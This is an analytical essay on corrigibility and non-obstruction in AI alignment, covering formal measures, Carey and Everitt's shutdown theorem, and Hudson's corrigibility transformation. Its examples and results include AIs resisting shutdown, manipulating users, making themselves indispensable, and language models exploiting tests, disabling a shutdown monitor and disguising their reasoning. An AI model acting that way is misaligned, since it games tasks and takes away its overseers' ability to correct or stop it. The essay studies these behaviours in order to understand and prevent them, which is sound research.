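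The strict inequality doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant raises both sides equally. Moving the zero doesn't affect a margin of a fixed number of points either, but changing the unit does. If every payoff is multiplied by 100, a loss of 1 point becomes a loss of 100. Setting the worst possible ending at zero for every goal may make the test far too easy. If the worst ending was originally −10,000, moving it to zero produces the second row of the table, where the AI can destroy half of the original 100 points and still pass. To use a percentage, somebody has to choose a meaningful zero for each goal in S.

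### Adding up the goals

Turner thinks of power as people's weighted average ability to achieve different goals. He notes that a non-obstructive AI doesn't reduce people's power for any weights on the goals in S. The reverse also holds, because if the AI makes one goal harder to achieve, people's power falls when nearly all the weight is on that goal. So the strict test avoids choosing weights, but only by forbidding every trade-off between goals. Collman at first suggested choosing S well and maximising the total across its goals, then withdrew the idea because the result looked nothing like corrigibility.

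Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, develop a measure that does add up the goals. A goal in their model is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. Its attainability, C, is the probability that the person reaches one of those states, reduced for delay. A person's power is then

log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the person's possible goals. The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice. Their AI tends to choose actions that increase an aggregate of this power over people and time. Because C always lies between 0 and 1, and 0 means that the person never reaches the goal, the scale has a fixed zero. The price is that goals are all-or-nothing.

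If we treat the payoffs for P and Q as percentage chances and ignore delay, then with ζ = 2 the current plan gives a sum of 0.4² + 1² = 1.16, and the advice gives 0.95² + 0.99² = 1.88. The advice increases power, so this AI would have a reason to give it. But the measure also favours goals that people can already attain reliably. If two goals each have a 50% chance, the sum is 0.5, and raising one to 90% while cutting the other to 10% increases it to 0.82. An AI that did this would count as empowering even though it had made one goal nearly hopeless, and it would clearly fail non-obstruction.

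The choice of goals matters here too. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world satisfies at least one goal, and a goal that nobody can reach adds nothing to the sum. One silly goal therefore can't spoil the result, as it can under non-obstruction. But all the goals count equally, so dividing one goal into a hundred slightly different versions gives it far more influence. This doesn't affect non-obstruction, because an AI that doesn't obstruct a goal doesn't obstruct a copy of it either.

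Collman's worry about corrigibility also seems justified. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, the AI usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the same approach, warns that such an AI might manipulate people's beliefs if that increased people's total power.

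Like Turner, Heitzig and Potham need a model of what people would do for each possible goal, and they allow for mistakes. In one example, a person chooses from a menu and picks the wrong option more often as the menu grows. The AI would offer a perfect chooser as many options as it could, but it limits the number for this person based on how reliable they are. In another example, the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and the AI asks for confirmation once before obeying if delay is discounted only slightly.

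The mistakes in these examples are random slips, which affect all goals in much the same way and so don't produce spikes. Collman's cases involve systematic errors, such as treating P and Q as the same goal. The framework could include such errors, but only if someone knew about them. Heitzig and Potham warn that convenient but inaccurate goal sets and world models could lead to "wishful thinking", especially about human behaviour.

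## Does non-obstruction still explain why we want corrigibility?

Turner's general reply to Collman is that non-obstruction is a frame for understanding corrigibility, not a rule for building or selecting AIs. Turner accepts that computing the attainable utility of every goal, with and without an AI, would be extremely hard. He compares his idea to Kepler's laws, which describe how planets move but are not a method for getting to the moon.

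Collman answered that non-obstruction over a set of goals must be some kind of constraint, and that this constraint rules out things people want, such as the advice about P and Q.

Collman is right about the strict version. An AI can give that advice and stay corrigible, since honest advice isn't manipulation. If people wanted corrigibility only as a means to strict non-obstruction, they should object to the advice, but they don't. The small margin that Turner and Collman agreed on removes the mismatch in this case.

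Turner's reply answers the complaint that nobody can compute the curves, since an explanation can refer to things nobody can measure. But the verdict still changes with S and the baseline. Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses around the sun, also depends on naming the right reference point, because seen from the earth the planets sometimes loop backwards. Turner's account has to specify S and the baseline, and give a reason for choosing them other than that they produce the answers he expects.

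### Option value, slow AIs and intentions

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Turner's post for the Alignment Newsletter, had other doubts. He started from the aim of making an AI that is good for people's goals. Nobody knows those goals, so the next aim is an AI that would be good whatever they are. That is also hard, because the AI would have to infer them, so one might settle for an AI that leaves people in control of which goals they pursue later. Shah agreed that non-obstruction expressed this last aim in terms of outcomes, but thought "preserve our option value" did so better.

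His phrase is closer to what people would say they want, and it doesn't mention a world with the AI off. But it leaves similar gaps, because somebody still has to decide when to count people's options and which options matter.

Shah also argued that corrigibility gives people more than non-obstruction if the AI is slow enough, because they can keep correcting it until it actively helps. He cited *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, which proves, for one model of misalignment, that people can correct a slow AI in a way that guarantees them a gain. Turner had said that corrigibility gets people "non-obstruction at best", because a fast AI can do damage before anyone corrects it. He then accepted that corrigibility and slowness, under certain assumptions about the environment and a further condition, would imply non-obstruction and perhaps more. He wrote the further condition only as a row of question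 marks, and thought it might depend on how intelligent the people are (pol) and which goals the AI must not obstruct (S).

Shah's point limits what non-obstruction can explain. An AI that does nothing is non-obstructive, but people usually correct an AI because they want it to do its job better. Turner can accept this, since he treats non-obstruction as a means to impact alignment. But then the hope of benefiting from the AI is also part of why we want corrigibility.

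Shah still had doubts about focusing on outcomes. He preferred methods that concern what an AI is trying to do, because these can work across many environments, whereas the attainable utility curves differ in each one. Turner agreed that people need fewer assumptions about the game if they know that the AI is intent aligned, and thought his frame helped explain this. Shah thought he would have understood the point without the frame.

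Turner's intent-based version of non-obstruction still needs a baseline. It describes an AI that tries not to lower anyone's attainable utility, and such an AI would have to compare its plans with something, so the AI would choose the baseline instead of the person analysing it.

### Non-obstruction in a causal model

Carey and Everitt make both choices explicit. In their model the AI acts, the human may ask it to shut down, and the AI acts again. The model is causal, which means that it works out each variable from earlier ones, so one can set a variable by hand and recalculate whatever depends on it. Three variables matter most:

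- **H** is the human's request, with 0 for "shut down" and 1 for "continue".
- **run** is 0 if the AI has shut down, along with any other AIs it has created. The paper calls this variable S, the letter used here for the set of goals.
- **U** is the human's utility.

The off baseline is E[U_run=0], the utility people could expect if everything happened as before up to the moment of shutdown, and run was then 0 whatever the AI had decided. An AI "weakly outperforms shutdown" if

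E[U] ≥ E[U_run=0]

and it is non-obstructive if this holds for every listed change in the human's utility, together with the change in behaviour paired with it.

This specifies where the two worlds diverge, but not what happens after the AI shuts down. The modeler still has to specify the value of U when run is 0, which depends on whether people would then work without the AI or start a copy of it.

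Carey and Everitt then define three properties.

**Obedience** means that the AI shuts down whenever the human asks:

P(run = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here "do" means setting the request by hand, so the AI has to obey even requests that this human would never have made.

**Vigilance** is a property of the human, who must ask for shutdown whenever continuing looks worse:

if E[U | what the human knows] < E[U_run=0 | what the human knows], then H = 0

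The AI ensures vigilance if the human is vigilant with probability 1. A human who always asks for shutdown is vigilant, but one who knows more about the AI's plans can ask less often and still be vigilant.

**Caution** means that shutting the AI down does no harm on average:

E[U_run=0] ≥ 0

where 0 stands for a neutral outcome. An AI with all three properties is "shutdown instructable", which is the paper's version of corrigibility.

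To see how the test works, suppose half of the chatbot's users like talking to it and half don't. Continuing is worth 1 to users who like it and −1 to those who don't, and shutting down is worth 0. Users ask for what they want unless the chatbot manipulates them into asking for the opposite.

One version of the chatbot never manipulates and always obeys. Another manipulates every user and then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so both versions keep talking to exactly the users who enjoy it. Now suppose the user's goal changes, and they care only about whether the chatbot obeys, valuing obedience at 1 and disobedience at −1.

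| Chatbot | Original goal | User only wants obedience | Shutdown, under either goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respects and obeys | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Manipulates and inverts | ½ | −1 | 0 |

Shutdown scores 0 for the changed goal because it happens to match half of the requests. The manipulating chatbot scores −1, so it is obstructive, even though it served the original goal perfectly.

The manipulating chatbot also obstructs a goal that concerns only conversation, so the argument does not need a goal of being obeyed, which may look circular because it obviously favours obedience. Suppose the users who liked talking now dislike it, and those who disliked it now like it, but manipulation still leads them to make the same requests as before. Those requests now match their tastes, but the chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask. It therefore talks only to the users who dislike talking, and scores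 −½ on average, against 0 for shutdown.

### The theorem and its proof

The paper's main result on non-obstruction, Theorem 14, is that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every vigilance-preserving change. A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant afterwards in every circumstance where they were vigilant before. This condition excludes, for example, people who stop paying attention to the AI once their goals change.

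To prove the first direction, suppose an obedient AI ensures vigilance. After any change that preserves vigilance, the AI is still obedient, because setting the request by hand overrides the human's new behaviour, and utility comes too late in the model to affect whether the AI shuts down. Wherever continuing looks worse than shutdown, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and gets it, so the result equals the baseline. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as shutdown, so the average can't fall below the baseline.

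Conversely, Carey and Everitt show that any AI lacking one of the two properties fails for some goal. If the human sometimes doesn't ask for shutdown when they should, the AI fails for a goal that heavily penalises it for running in those cases. If the AI sometimes disobeys, we can change the human's behaviour so that they make the request it would ignore, and choose a goal that heavily penalises the AI for running after that request. The penalty applies only while the AI is running, so it doesn't change the shutdown baseline, and a large enough penalty pushes E[U] below that baseline.

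The theorem therefore covers a very broad S, including goals invented to punish a particular AI. Turner had to exclude silly goals, but they cause no problem under the new baseline. The goal that nobody ever activates an AI has already failed by the time the human can ask for shutdown, so it fails whether the AI continues or not. The same is true of a goal to preserve a lump of coal that the AI burned earlier. The advice about P and Q also passes if the AI gives it before the human can ask for shutdown, because people then have the advice either way.

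### Making itself indispensable

The drawback is that any damage the AI does before the possible shutdown also appears on both sides of the comparison. Suppose an AI takes over a country's electricity network and lets the old control rooms decay. Switching the AI off would then cause blackouts. The first row of the table shows example numbers for this case, and the second describes an AI that cures a disease and then refuses to stop when it becomes a nuisance.

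| AI | Never activated | Shut down later | Continues | At least as good as shutdown? | At least as good as never activating it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the grid | 0 | −10 | −5 | Yes | No |
| Won't stop | 0 | 8 | 5 | No | Yes |

The grid AI passes the shutdown test because −5 is better than −10, but it fails Turner's because −5 is worse than 0. It can be perfectly obedient, since a vigilant human has no reason to ask for a shutdown that would make things worse. Carey and Everitt recognise this loophole and say such an AI makes itself "indispensable". The AI that won't stop fails the shutdown test and passes Turner's, though it would presumably fail Turner's stricter requirement that non-obstruction hold throughout the game after activation.

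Caution closes the loophole. The grid AI isn't cautious, because shutting it down gives −10. If an AI has all three properties, then

E[U] ≥ E[U_run=0] ≥ 0

and people end up no worse than neutral. Theorem 14 doesn't require caution, which is why the paper treats non-obstruction as weaker than shutdown instructability.

But caution also requires choosing a baseline, because the paper lets 0 stand for whatever level of utility is required. To recover Turner's comparison, 0 must be the value of never activating the AI, so somebody still has to describe that world. Caution also applies only to the human's actual utility function. If it were extended to every goal in S, the silly goals and the burned coal would count against the AI again, because shutting it down would still leave utility below zero for those goals.

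Vigilance and caution are also hard to check in practice. Carey and Everitt note that checking them directly requires the human's true utility function, and that anyone who had that function could simply build an AI to maximise it. For caution, they suggest approximations such as attainable utility preservation. This penalty, which Turner helped to develop, needs its own baseline.

### Does the theorem vindicate Turner?

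Michael Dennis suggested in a comment on Turner's post that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. Carey and Everitt say their theorem partly confirms this, and that their analysis "vindicates" the idea that non-obstruction can motivate corrigibility.

Their best evidence is the comparison with an AI that shuts down whenever it should, whatever the human asks. The manipulating chatbot is such an AI, and it was obstructive once the user's goal changed. Any restriction on the changes that makes such AIs non-obstructive also makes shutdown-instructable ones non-obstructive, but some restrictions work only for the shutdown-instructable ones. So letting people correct an AI protects them against changes that the AI's good judgement alone doesn't protect them against.

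That partly supports Turner's idea. The model deals with shutdown, whereas Turner's corrigibility also includes modifying the AI and forbids manipulation. A shutdown-instructable AI can still manipulate people if it does enough good at the same time. In the paper's example, it cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. An equivalence also holds in both directions, so it can't show that people want corrigibility for the sake of non-obstruction rather than the reverse.

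Turner himself described AIs that nobody could correct but that obstructed nobody, such as one that empowers people whatever their goals. Under the theorem, any AI that disobeys is obstructive, because the set of goals always includes one for which its disobedience is disastrous. Dennis's conjecture is false with Turner's baseline and a moderate set of goals S, but mostly true with the shutdown baseline and an S that includes nearly every goal. Whether the conjecture holds therefore depends on the choice of baseline and S, as does whether a single AI counts as obstructive.

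Turner doesn't appear to have revised the account. A later version of his post changes "modern-day AIs" to "2020-era AIs" in its examples of non-obstructive AIs, but it keeps the same definition and doesn't specify S or the off world any further. The post is now in his collection *Thoughts on Corrigibility*, whose introduction describes the writings as part of his view of alignment but "not yet woven into a coherent narrative".

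### Acting as if updates were rejected

A more recent method makes an AI accept correction without settling either choice. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with an AI that has some goal and gives it the ability to refuse updates to that goal at no cost. Shutdown counts as an update. Training then rewards each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the AI refused any update, plus a small bonus for accepting:

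reward = value of the action if updates are rejected + δ if the AI accepts them

The AI receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and cares about no later reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal.

Suppose a robot has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. Using made-up numbers, going straight to the target is worth 10 if the robot refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, and pressing the button first is worth 9. Under its original goal, the robot would go straight and refuse shutdown, or press the button first if it couldn't refuse. Now suppose that accepting shutdown scores what refusing would have scored, plus a bonus of 0.1. Going straight and accepting then scores 10.1, while pressing the button and accepting scores 9.1, so the robot goes straight and accepts shutdown.

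This counterfactual is much easier to estimate than Turner's. It concerns one goal and one decision. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcomes, so the AI can learn the values from ordinary experience.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested agents in a gridworld based on the robot example. The gridworld had authorised and unauthorised shutdown tiles, and agents were supposed to disable only the unauthorised ones. Agents trained with the transformation usually did so, while agents with ordinary training, extra rewards for updates or a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did.

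In another gridworld, agents picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update. The transformation again came closest to the intended behaviour. Large rewards for updates did about as well, but they sometimes led agents to ignore ripe fruit next to them and go looking for an update.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. The change was only in the prompt, and the table shows averages over the three models.

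| | Goal: pass the tests | Same goal, told it can disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The transformation nearly eliminated attempts to avoid shutdown, but the models cheated as often as before. This is the intended result, since the method keeps the original goal and removes only the resistance to correction.

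These experiments measure whether an AI accepts updates and how well it serves its original goal. They don't test non-obstruction, which concerns whether people can still achieve a range of goals of their own. Of the three requirements in Carey and Everitt's work, Hudson claims to meet only the one about shutting down on request, not the ones about keeping people informed and making shutdown harmless to the original goal.

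The paper also gives reasons for wanting corrigibility that don't mention a world where the AI is off. The developer may specify the wrong goal, the AI may learn the right one badly, or people may change their minds. Turner would say that these problems matter because they affect people's ability to get what they want, and accepting updates doesn't always protect that ability. Hudson acknowledges that an AI that accepts every update can still do significant damage before anyone asks for one.
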